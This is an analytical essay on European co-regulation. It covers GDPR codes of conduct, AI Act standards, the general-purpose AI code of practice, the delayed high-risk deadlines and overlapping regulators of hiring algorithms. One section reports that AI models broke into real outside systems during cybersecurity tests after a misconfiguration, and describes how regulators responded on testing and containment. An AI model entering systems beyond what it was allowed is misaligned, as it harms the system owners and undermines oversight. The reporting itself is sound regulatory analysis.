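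The EDPB's public register, *Codes of conduct*, held at least 28 codes by summer 2026. The Commission seems to have undercounted, which would make growth look faster than it was. At least nine of the national codes in the register have approval or accreditation dates before July 2024. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map published in April, shows 21 codes. It leaves out several in the register but includes a French retail code that was still pending in CNIL's January version. There is no single reliable total, but all the counts are low for a law that covers millions of organisations.

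The 28 codes are also unevenly spread. They come from 11 of the 30 countries that apply the GDPR, and six are from Austria. Three of the Austrian codes belong to branches of its chamber of commerce, which every business must join. An association with compulsory members and a steady income can fund a project that takes years, but most trade associations have neither.

A few codes cover very small fields. The EDPB lists one for the pastoral work of Danish parish councils and another for a group of Portuguese municipalities.

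Certification has done no better. Authorities approved the first national scheme and the first European seal only in 2022. The EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks* listed at least ten schemes in August 2026, four of them European seals. Two of the four belong to the owner of Europrivacy, a scheme that was extended this year to companies outside the EU that receive personal data from the EU. According to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*, these companies must suspend transfers if they can no longer meet the standards.

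### Why so few

The cost of monitoring is mostly fixed, which makes a code hard to start. Suppose a monitoring body costs 300,000 euros a year and membership is worth 5,000 euros a year to each company. With 20 members, each pays 15,000 euros and loses 10,000. The code breaks even at 60 members, but the first 59 have to join before it does. (The figures are invented.)

The authority must publish an approved code, which adds to the problem because a company can then follow the code without joining. It gets most of the guidance free and gives up only the formal proof of adherence, which is worth little to a company whose customers never ask for it.

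Sharing a monitor between codes may lower the cost. SCOPE Europe also monitors the Data Pro Code, which covers Dutch technology companies. Its *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* reports that the core procedures need little change from one code to the next. It describes the remaining differences between national accreditation requirements as mainly formal and recommends removing them. SCOPE Europe sells monitoring, so it has an interest in more codes, but it also knows better than most what they cost to run.

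Europrivacy describes a 2025 Commission proposal that authorities should consider the needs of somewhat larger companies, those with fewer than 750 employees, when they encourage codes and certification. The proposal probably won't produce many more codes because it leaves the monitoring requirement unchanged.

European codes are meant to remove differences between countries, but the drugs industry shows how long they can take. Spain's authority approved a national code for clinical trials in February 2022. The industry's European federation, EFPIA, submitted its own code on the same subject to the Belgian authority only after September 2024.

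### The Dutch codes before the GDPR

The Netherlands had tried the idea much earlier. From 1989, Dutch law let a sector submit a privacy code to the national authority, which could declare that the code applied the law correctly. Over the next two decades, about 20 sectors obtained this approval, including banks, insurers and direct marketers. For *Going Dutch?* (2013), Hirsch interviewed people who had taken part in the system.

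Hirsch's account is broadly favourable. Industry negotiators explained how their businesses used data, officials explained what the law required, and the resulting codes fitted each sector better than general guidance could have. But the negotiations were often slow, and enforcement of the codes was weak. Interviews with participants are also likely to favour the system, because people who have spent years negotiating a code tend to believe it was worthwhile.

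Before the GDPR, Dutch law didn't require codes to have an accredited monitoring body. Under the GDPR, the EDPB required associations to have all existing codes reviewed against the new law and approved again. The register now lists two Dutch codes, the Data Pro Code and one for electricity and gas networks. Not all of the 20 older codes were still current in 2018, and some sectors may have thought the GDPR clear enough without a code. But the Netherlands still has its habit of negotiation and now produces far fewer codes under the stricter conditions, which supports what businesses told the Commission about the burden.

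The monitoring requirement still has a purpose. The National Law Review's *Dutch Data Pro Code Approved* reports that the Dutch authority approved that code before any body was accredited to monitor it. Until one was, nobody outside the authority was checking whether signatories kept to the code, much as with the older Dutch codes.

### Does any code govern algorithmic decisions?

None of the codes or certification schemes in these lists is specifically about automated decisions. The closest codes concern credit and recruitment agencies.

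| Code | What it covers | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, credit information systems | Data that lenders share about borrowers, including its use in automated scoring | A dedicated body, accredited in October 2022 |
| Germany, credit agencies | How long agencies may keep data | TIGGES DCO, a company in Düsseldorf |
| Italy, job agencies | Personal data at employment agencies | A dedicated body, accredited in January 2024 |
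| Luxembourg, temporary work | Personal data at temporary employment agencies | ESCEM, a non-profit association |

The Italian credit code comes closest, and it is the only code that clearly deals with scoring. It sets conditions for automated credit scoring, such as regular checks of the models and an explanation for refused applicants who ask for one. The code exists partly because the legislature insisted on it. It replaced an older code that Italian law had made compulsory, and in 2018 the legislature gave the industry a deadline to submit a new version.

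The hiring company recruits for itself, not as an agency, so neither employment code is written for it. An employers' association could still write one. The GDPR's illustrative list of subjects for codes includes fair processing and people's rights. The code could specify, for example, what a recruiter must do before a rejection no longer counts as solely automated, which the SCHUFA judgment left open for recruitment. It would guide employers until a court ruled, but it wouldn't bind the court.

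CNIL's January map includes a certification scheme for human resources. A certificate might reassure a company that buys payroll services, but a job applicant would learn from it only that someone had checked the processing against the scheme's criteria. Whether the check includes comparing men's and women's scores depends on who wrote the criteria and what they thought mattered.

### Expertise, capture and the missing public

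The main argument for letting industry draft the rules is that it knows more than regulators. The EDPB expects authorities to learn from codes how a sector uses data in practice. People may also follow rules more willingly if their own association wrote them, though the evidence for this is mostly participants' own accounts. No study has compared how organisations inside and outside an approved GDPR code treat people's data.

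There is better evidence that an approved code can favour industry too much. A German authority had approved a code that let the country's credit agencies keep a record of a person's discharge from insolvency debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted the same information after six months. Two people went to court after SCHUFA, one of the agencies, refused to delete their records, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice held that agencies could not keep the data longer than the public register did. It added that a code could not be taken into account if it led to a different result from the GDPR's own balancing of interests.

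The agencies have since revised their code, but for years it made renting a flat or getting a loan harder for people who had been through insolvency, and those people had no real part in writing it. Economists and political scientists call this capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. It can happen without bad faith, because an authority that negotiates with one side for months hears about that side's difficulties in detail and may hear from nobody else.

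Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to bring in public interest groups as a third party, which would see everything the agency saw, take part in negotiations and be able to take companies to court if the agency did not. The GDPR goes much less far, since it asks associations only to consult the people affected where feasible. Consulting job applicants would be feasible, because trade unions and disability groups could speak for them. An authority could refuse to consider a draft code until the association had answered these groups' objections in writing.

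Independence is also a weak point in monitoring. The EDPB lists SCOPE Europe as both the owner and the monitoring body of the EU Cloud Code. Spain's advertising code, Austria's code for internet providers and the European code for clinical research contractors all have internal monitors. The GDPR allows these arrangements if the supervisory authority is satisfied that the monitor can act independently. But members' fees normally pay for the monitoring, so a body that excludes many members loses income.

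Some codes do give individuals an extra way to resolve disputes. JD Supra reports that Spain's clinical trials code sets up a mediation procedure, which is likely to be quicker than a complaint to the authority or a lawsuit. Mediation could help an applicant whose CV the software had misread, but it would be less useful against a bias that shows up only when somebody compares thousands of applicants.

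Australia gives the regulator more bargaining power. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes on harmful material, and the eSafety Commissioner registers a code only if it offers appropriate safeguards. If it doesn't, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. In 2023 the Commissioner registered six codes and refused two because they did too little about child abuse material. The refused codes covered messaging services and a broad group of websites, apps and file storage, and the Commissioner's own standards for those services took effect in December 2024. Search companies also had to redraft their code before registration because they were adding generative AI to their products.

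The Australian codes bind every company in the sector, whether or not it belongs to the association. A European data protection authority that rejects a weak code for hiring software has no comparable power, so employers continue under the general duty to treat applicants fairly, an outcome some may have preferred from the start.

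## Are codes of practice and technical standards doing the same job for AI?

Unlike a data protection authority, the European Commission can write the technical detail for high-risk systems itself if nobody else does so adequately. The AI Act also gives companies a stronger reason to follow approved detail. Of its two co-regulatory routes, harmonised standards mainly serve high-risk systems such as recruitment software, while a code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses.

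### How the two routes work

Article 40 of the Act governs harmonised standards. The process runs like this:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards institutes such as Germany's DIN.
2. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts the text. The national institutes collect comments and vote.
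3. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

An authority that tests the hiring software and finds that it ranks women too low can still act against the vendor, but it must first rebut the presumption. A vendor may also ignore the standard and show compliance some other way. This choice matters more for biometric systems, because a vendor that does not apply harmonised standards in full must have an outside body assess its product, while a recruitment vendor assesses its own product in either case.

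Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, for example one that neglects fundamental rights. It must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its alternative is at least equivalent.

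| | GDPR code of conduct | Harmonised standard | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | A trade association | Committees of the European standards bodies | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed |
| Who accepts it | A data protection authority | The Commission | The Commission, after hearing the member states |
| What a company gains | One element of proof | A presumption of compliance | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
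| Who checks the company | An accredited monitoring body and the authority | For recruitment software, the vendor itself and then national authorities | The AI Office |

### Turning a duty into a test

Article 9 requires the vendor of the hiring software to identify risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An inspector with only those words must argue with the vendor about almost everything. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for Article 9, explains in 71 pages how a vendor should do this and what records to keep. The table applies some of its main steps to the hiring software, with invented checks in the last column.

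| Duty in Article 9 | What the draft adds | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Steps that trace a hazard through a scenario to a harm | Does the file trace biased hiring records to women missing interviews? |
| Test the system | A test plan, monitoring and a report | Did the vendor run every planned test and report the bad results? |
| Reduce risks through design first | An order of controls, and verification of each | Did the vendor try retraining the model before it wrote a warning? |
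| Judge the remaining risk | Criteria for acceptability, written under a management policy | Did the criteria exist before the test results? |

An inspector can answer these questions from documents, and two inspectors would probably reach the same answers. The draft also covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the vendor. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 turned down joint work on risk management with the international standards bodies because of "the specificities of the European context".

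The draft's scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two vendors could therefore both follow the draft even if one requires women's shortlisting rate to be at least 80% of men's and the other requires 95%.

A committee could write a number into the standard, but the right number depends on what fairness means. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women meet the job requirements. Software that shortlists exactly those 800 people makes no mistakes, but it shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men and so fails the American four-fifths test. To reach 0.8 while still shortlisting 800 people, it would have to choose about 444 men and 356 women, rejecting 56 qualified men and accepting 56 women who do not meet the requirements. If the requirements favour men, that may be the fairer result. An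 engineer can measure both outcomes, but choosing between them is a question of equality law, and the EU legislature has not set a figure.

The draft addresses this problem in an annex on fundamental rights, which covers how protection varies and how to set criteria for interference with a right. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but contains no requirements. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would probably do the real rule-making. Judging by this draft, those bodies have written detailed rules about procedure and left the hardest choice to each vendor.

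### Three years of drafting

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the first deadline passes, the Commission updates its request and sets a new one for August |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline also missed, the standards bodies adopt a faster procedure |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management goes out for comment |
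| October 2026 | The Commission publishes its first reference to a finished standard |

Some of the delay came from the legislature. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began with a text that politicians were still changing. The committee also had to agree on methods in a field with few settled ones.

The only finished standard with a published reference is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it took effect. The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for matters such as testing, data handling and incident reporting. At the hiring vendor, these procedures would set out who may release a retrained model and who must respond when an employer reports odd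 rankings.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes it more modestly, explaining that "quality" here means compliance with the law. A vendor could run excellent procedures and still sell a mediocre ranking tool, and the presumption of conformity covers only the procedures.

The other standards, on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards, counts 18 publications by the committee and 35 projects under way, but most of the 18 have no legal effect under the Act. One of them sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

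iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry, shows that the draft on risk management reached the comment stage almost 15 months late and lists 30 March 2027 for publication. The Commission took about three months to publish its reference to EN 18286 after the standards bodies had adopted it. If it takes as long again, vendors will have the presumption for risk management from about the end of June 2027, five months before their duties begin. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for at least 12.

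The faster procedure may help, but it leaves less opportunity to correct a draft. National institutes normally comment on a draft in a public enquiry and then vote formally on the corrected text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows them to skip that vote if the enquiry goes well, and holds their comments over for the next version. It describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. But if a disability group finds a gap during the enquiry, the Commission could still grant a presumption of conformity to a text that contains it.

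### How the legislature moved the dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start depend on the standards. The duties would have applied a few months after it confirmed that enough support was available, or on a final date if it never did. Parliament and the member states rejected the condition and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

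Recital 40 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) attributes the delay to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. It also states that the added costs of starting on time would have outweighed the benefits. Since common specifications were late too, the fallback in Article 41 of the AI Act did not prevent the delay.

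Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems on the Act's list, which include recruitment software. That deadline moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products such as medical devices moved back 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The Commission must now also request standards that let manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and older product laws together, which gives the standards bodies more work.

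### Needed time, or lost protection?

One argument for the delay is that, without a standard, a vendor that wants to comply has to guess what counts as an adequate bias test and may have to rebuild its product when the standard appears. A large vendor can absorb that cost, but a small one may not be able to. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Companies mostly supported the Act's aims but described uncertainty, fear and time pressure. The effects they reported or expected included avoiding high-risk products and deliberately not complying. The study had support from the German AI Association, a trade body, and 15 interviews can't show how common these reactions are. However, civil society groups also asked for timely guidance and standards.

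Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased too. This is weaker evidence, since banks would welcome a delay to a costly duty whether or not they were ready for it.

The case against concerns the applicants the software scores. If the hiring company starts scoring in April 2027 at the planned rate of 4,500 applications a year, it will score 3,000 before the vendor's duties begin. Until then, the AI Act also does not require employers to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system. The GDPR and equality law still apply, but under them a rejected applicant has to discover a bias that the AI Act would have required the vendor to look for.

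For some products, the loss will last much longer than 16 months, because the exemption for systems already on the market moved with the start date. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly. It now covers a vendor that launched its software in autumn 2026, which would have had to comply from the first sale under the old timetable. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that simplification must not erode rights, and the extended exemption is the clearest example of how it could.

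Each side has a point about some of the duties. A vendor can reasonably ask for an agreed method before it must prove that its testing is adequate, but nobody needs a technical standard to keep logs or to tell applicants that software will score their applications. The legislature could have let the logging and disclosure duties start in August 2026 and postponed the rest.

Fixed dates were probably the better choice, because many of the people who write the standards work for companies that gain from a delay. Under the Commission's plan, slow drafting would have postponed those companies' duties. But with fixed dates, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Raposo, who objects to the substance of the duties, argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

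### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

A trade association that drafts a GDPR code openly represents its own sector, but it is harder to see whose interests a standards committee represents. National institutes choose the delegates, who need time, expertise and usually an employer willing to pay for both. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

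Who holds the majority on a standards committee matters more when the standard touches on discrimination than when it covers plugs. Membership counts don't show who wins the arguments, though, and committees need the knowledge of engineers who build AI systems. Trade unions and consumer groups can attend and comment, but only the national institutes vote.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show why the composition of a private committee is a legal question. In one case, James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder blamed a swelling mineral in the rock. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. In October 2016 the Court held that it had the power to interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law.

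If the standards are law, people should be able to read them. CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in their standards, which national institutes sell. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not abolish the copyright or order anyone to publish every standard free of charge.

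An applicant who wants to know how vendors must organise their testing can therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286. Access to drafts is different. DIN listed the German edition of the draft on risk management from €173.40 while it was open for comment, from 11 September to 11 November 2026, although it normally lets people read open drafts free on its website.

The Court also left open whether the public may see how a committee reached its text. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and wanted transparency like that of the Commission's own expert groups. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2025. The Commission replied that participants share these documents among themselves, and that data protection and copyright prevent publication of the minutes. Neither reason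 seems to prevent publication of a list of participating organisations or a summary of who objected to what. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but her recommendations do not bind it.

The standards bodies have answers to most of these criticisms. Their procedure relies on consensus among national delegations, and anyone interested can comment through a national institute during the enquiry. Sales of the standards help pay for the work, so if access were free, taxpayers or large companies would have to fund more of it. The bodies can also point to outside participation. Smith lists 17 partner or liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports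 that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

That is more than the GDPR guarantees for a code of conduct. It does not address the complaint about secrecy, and funding could come from elsewhere. A committee that publishes its reasons would also help the Court, whose judges may one day have to decide what counts as an "objective" criterion for acceptable discrimination.

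### The code for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards by October 2026. The code of practice covers the ground instead.

The AI Office began drafting the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, among them vice-chair Markus Anderljung, who had written *From Principles to Rules* with Schuett. The chairs published three drafts, missed the 2 May 2025 deadline and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for new models began.

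The participants did not have equal access. Campaigners complained that the largest developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while most others sent written comments. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported a further complaint to the Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the work.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two concern all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. If the hiring vendor builds its scoring software on such a model, the transparency chapter should get it documentation of what the model can do and where it fails. The third chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once developers have used more than 10^25 computing operations in training.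 Its signatories promise to

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess the model for four risks, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- look for other systemic risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights;
- let qualified outsiders evaluate the model in many cases;
- protect the model against theft;
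- send the AI Office a report on the model's safety when they release it;
- report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

An early draft of the code of practice listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The final version does not, so the code gives job applicants less protection than the standards do. Signatories define for themselves the levels of risk at which they will stop or add safeguards, just as a hiring vendor sets its own criteria under the draft standard on risk management.

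Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

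The code's legal position became slightly weaker in 2026. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU. The amending regulation removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect", and required the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The EU thus gave up a way to make a code binding on a whole sector, as Australia's codes are.

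### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties in the first year after they began. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the code alone.

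The first serious dispute concerned tests. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. According to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the agenda for the 17 September meeting of the European AI Board, which is made up of national representatives, included both enforcement priorities and recent incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they test and contain their models.

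Some lawyers think the EU has no power over tests in which AI models entered outside systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies had planned simulations, so they can argue that they never tested in real-world conditions, though the owners of the systems their models entered would find that argument hard to accept.

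The exclusion is less helpful if the model was already on sale, because a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk then apply to it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, those duties apply even earlier, from the start of the main training run. The guidelines do not bind courts, and no court has yet ruled on the question. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

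Both companies have signed the code, whose safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. If the lawyers are right, the code contains promises about internal testing that the Commission cannot enforce, so for those tests it is closer to self-regulation than co-regulation.

### Evaluators whom the companies chose

Two developers went beyond both routes in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential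 information and ask to delay publication. No law requires either arrangement, although the code asks its signatories for outside evaluation in many cases. The evaluators may learn more than a regulator would from a company's own report, and the hiring vendor's customers have nothing comparable. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the public authority that employs them can order the bank to change, whereas METR can publish a warning but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

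## Who is in charge when several regulators cover the same algorithm?

Unlike the AI developers that picked their own evaluators, the hiring company cannot choose who supervises it. At least four public authorities in its own country could look into the scoring software, each under a different law.

| Authority | What it would ask | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Does the company use applicants' data lawfully, and can applicants have a decision explained and reviewed? | Ban the processing, or fine up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
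| Equality body | Does the ranking disadvantage women, older people or another protected group without good reason? | Support applicants' claims and, in many countries, investigate or go to court |
| Labour inspectorate | Did the company follow employment law? | Inspect workplaces, with other powers that differ by country |
| AI market surveillance authority | Did the vendor test the product, and does the employer follow the instructions? | Demand documents, order the product off the market, or fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

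Each government chooses its own market surveillance authority for the AI Act, the national body that checks whether products on sale meet EU law. Spain created a new agency, while other countries are relying on existing regulators. Employment law can also vary by country. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 2(11) still lets countries keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. In the Netherlands, a bill would have let labour inspectors check whether employers' hiring methods guarded against discrimination, but the Senate rejected it in March 2024.

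Authorities applying different laws can find different faults in the same software. In Italy, the delivery company Deliveroo used an algorithm to rank its couriers and let those with high scores book shifts first. In December 2020 a labour court in Bologna held that the system discriminated, because couriers lost points for missing a shift even when they were on strike. The court awarded the trade unions €50,000. In July 2021 the data protection authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because it had not explained the system properly to couriers. Neither the court nor the authority had to decide the issue the other ruled on.

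### Why broad principles make overlap harder

Two police officers will agree about whether a car broke a speed limit but may disagree about whether its speed was reasonable. Regulators may likewise disagree about whether the hiring company's algorithm is fair, and they also work under different statutes.

Suppose the software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, so that women are shortlisted at 0.7 times the rate of men. The company explained the software to applicants, and a recruiter read every application, so the data protection authority may see nothing unfair. The equality body will want the company to justify the gap. The AI authority may find that the vendor tested its product properly and met the minimum ratio of 0.65 that the vendor had set. The company could close the gap by adding points to every woman's score, but it would then probably be discriminating against men.

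A numerical rule would remove the conflict between authorities only if they shared it, but even different numbers would help the company. If the equality body required a ratio of 0.8 and the AI authority accepted 0.65, the company would know both numbers in advance and could aim for the higher one. It cannot do this when each authority has its own unwritten reading of a principle.

Overlap can also leave gaps, because each authority may assume that another is dealing with a problem. The division of work between vendor and employer makes this more likely. Many respondents told the DRCF that they worried about off-the-shelf algorithms, partly because it can be unclear who is responsible when one causes harm.

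The opposite danger is two penalties for the same conduct. In 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its bulk-mail discounts. The competition authority then fined bpost €37.4 million over the same discounts, and a court later annulled the first fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. But in March 2022 the Court of Justice held that two sets of proceedings can be lawful if clear rules make them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate closely, and the total penalty is proportionate.

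For an employer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines in the table are €80 million under the GDPR and €60 million under the AI Act. An authority setting a fine under the AI Act must take account of fines other authorities have imposed for the same activity, so the employer is unlikely to receive both maximum fines.

### Testing for bias without breaking data protection law

In November 2024 Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published the results of its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some had guessed applicants' sex and ethnic origin from details such as their names. Companies can use such guesses to check for bias, but the ICO found that they were too inaccurate for this and that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge.

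Asking applicants directly would be more accurate, but it is legally difficult in the EU. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the hiring company can compare men's and women's scores fairly easily. Ethnic origin, health and the GDPR's other special categories are much harder to use. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR generally prevents organisations from using such data to test for discrimination, unless a national law allows it or people give valid consent, which job applicants can rarely do.

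The AI Act's exception for bias testing partly resolves this conflict. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to employers and moved it from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The Commission had wanted to allow such processing wherever it was "necessary". According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), Parliament and the member states restored the stricter test, "strictly necessary".

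Article 4a sets six conditions, all of which the company must meet. The second column suggests what a check for ethnic bias might involve.

| Condition | What the hiring company might do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Begin with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | Replace names with codes and store the answers apart from the applications |
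| Strict, documented control of access | Let two named analysts see the answers, and no recruiters |
| No access for other parties | Send the vendor totals, not individual answers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Delete the answers, and ask new applicants next time |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | Record what the invented CVs could not reveal |

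Invented CVs would show whether the software reacts to names but could easily miss a tendency to mark down people from certain postcodes or schools, which may affect one ethnic group more than others. The company therefore has a reasonable case for asking real applicants, though a data protection authority could still decide that the company should have tried harder with invented CVs.

The fourth condition causes a practical problem because the employer has the applicants' answers, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The vendor can learn from totals that the software ranks one group too low, but may not learn why. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an employer may share the answers with a vendor that acts only on its instructions.

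The company can rely on Article 4a before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, because the article is in the first chapter of the Act, which already applies. But testing remains optional for employers, and the article leaves the authorities to resolve their own disagreements. An equality body could criticise the company for testing too little while the data protection authority criticised it for collecting too much data.

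The UK Parliament resolved more of the conflict itself. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, provided they do not use it to make decisions about particular people. The companies that the ICO audited could probably have relied on this if they had asked applicants for the data instead of guessing it. But this permission protects applicants less than Article 4a does, because an organisation doesn't first have to show that other data would be inadequate.

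### Coordination instead of merger

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that legislatures often give several agencies power over the same matter, and that merging agencies rarely solves the problem because it creates new overlaps at the new boundaries. They would keep the shared powers and require agencies to coordinate, for example by consulting one another, signing formal agreements or writing rules together.

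In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated greenhouse gases from cars, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulated the same cars' fuel economy. In 2010 the two agencies issued joint rules so that a manufacturer could design one range of cars to satisfy both. This worked partly because burning less fuel produces less carbon dioxide. Regulators of hiring software have a harder task, because collecting more data to detect bias can reduce applicants' privacy.

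Europe has tried four forms of coordination, which differ mainly in what happens when authorities disagree.

| Arrangement | Example | If authorities disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary forum | Britain's DRCF | Each keeps its own view |
| Lead authority | The GDPR's one-stop-shop | The European Data Protection Board decides |
| Duty to consult | *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* | The authority that consults must respect an existing decision |
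| Central body | The AI Office, for some systems | The AI Office decides |

### Britain's voluntary forum

The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became a full member in 2021. The forum has no powers of its own.

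The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) explains that the FCA might look mainly at how a firm governs its algorithms and who is accountable for the results, while the ICO might examine both the results and how the software handles personal data. The DRCF's members compared their legal powers to inspect algorithms. They found that the audit market lacked specific rules and standards outside highly regulated fields such as health and aviation, and suggested that regulators might write audit standards or accredit auditors.

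However, the paper opens with a note that it does not indicate the current or future policy of any member, so a company could follow it carefully and still have no assurance from any of the four members.

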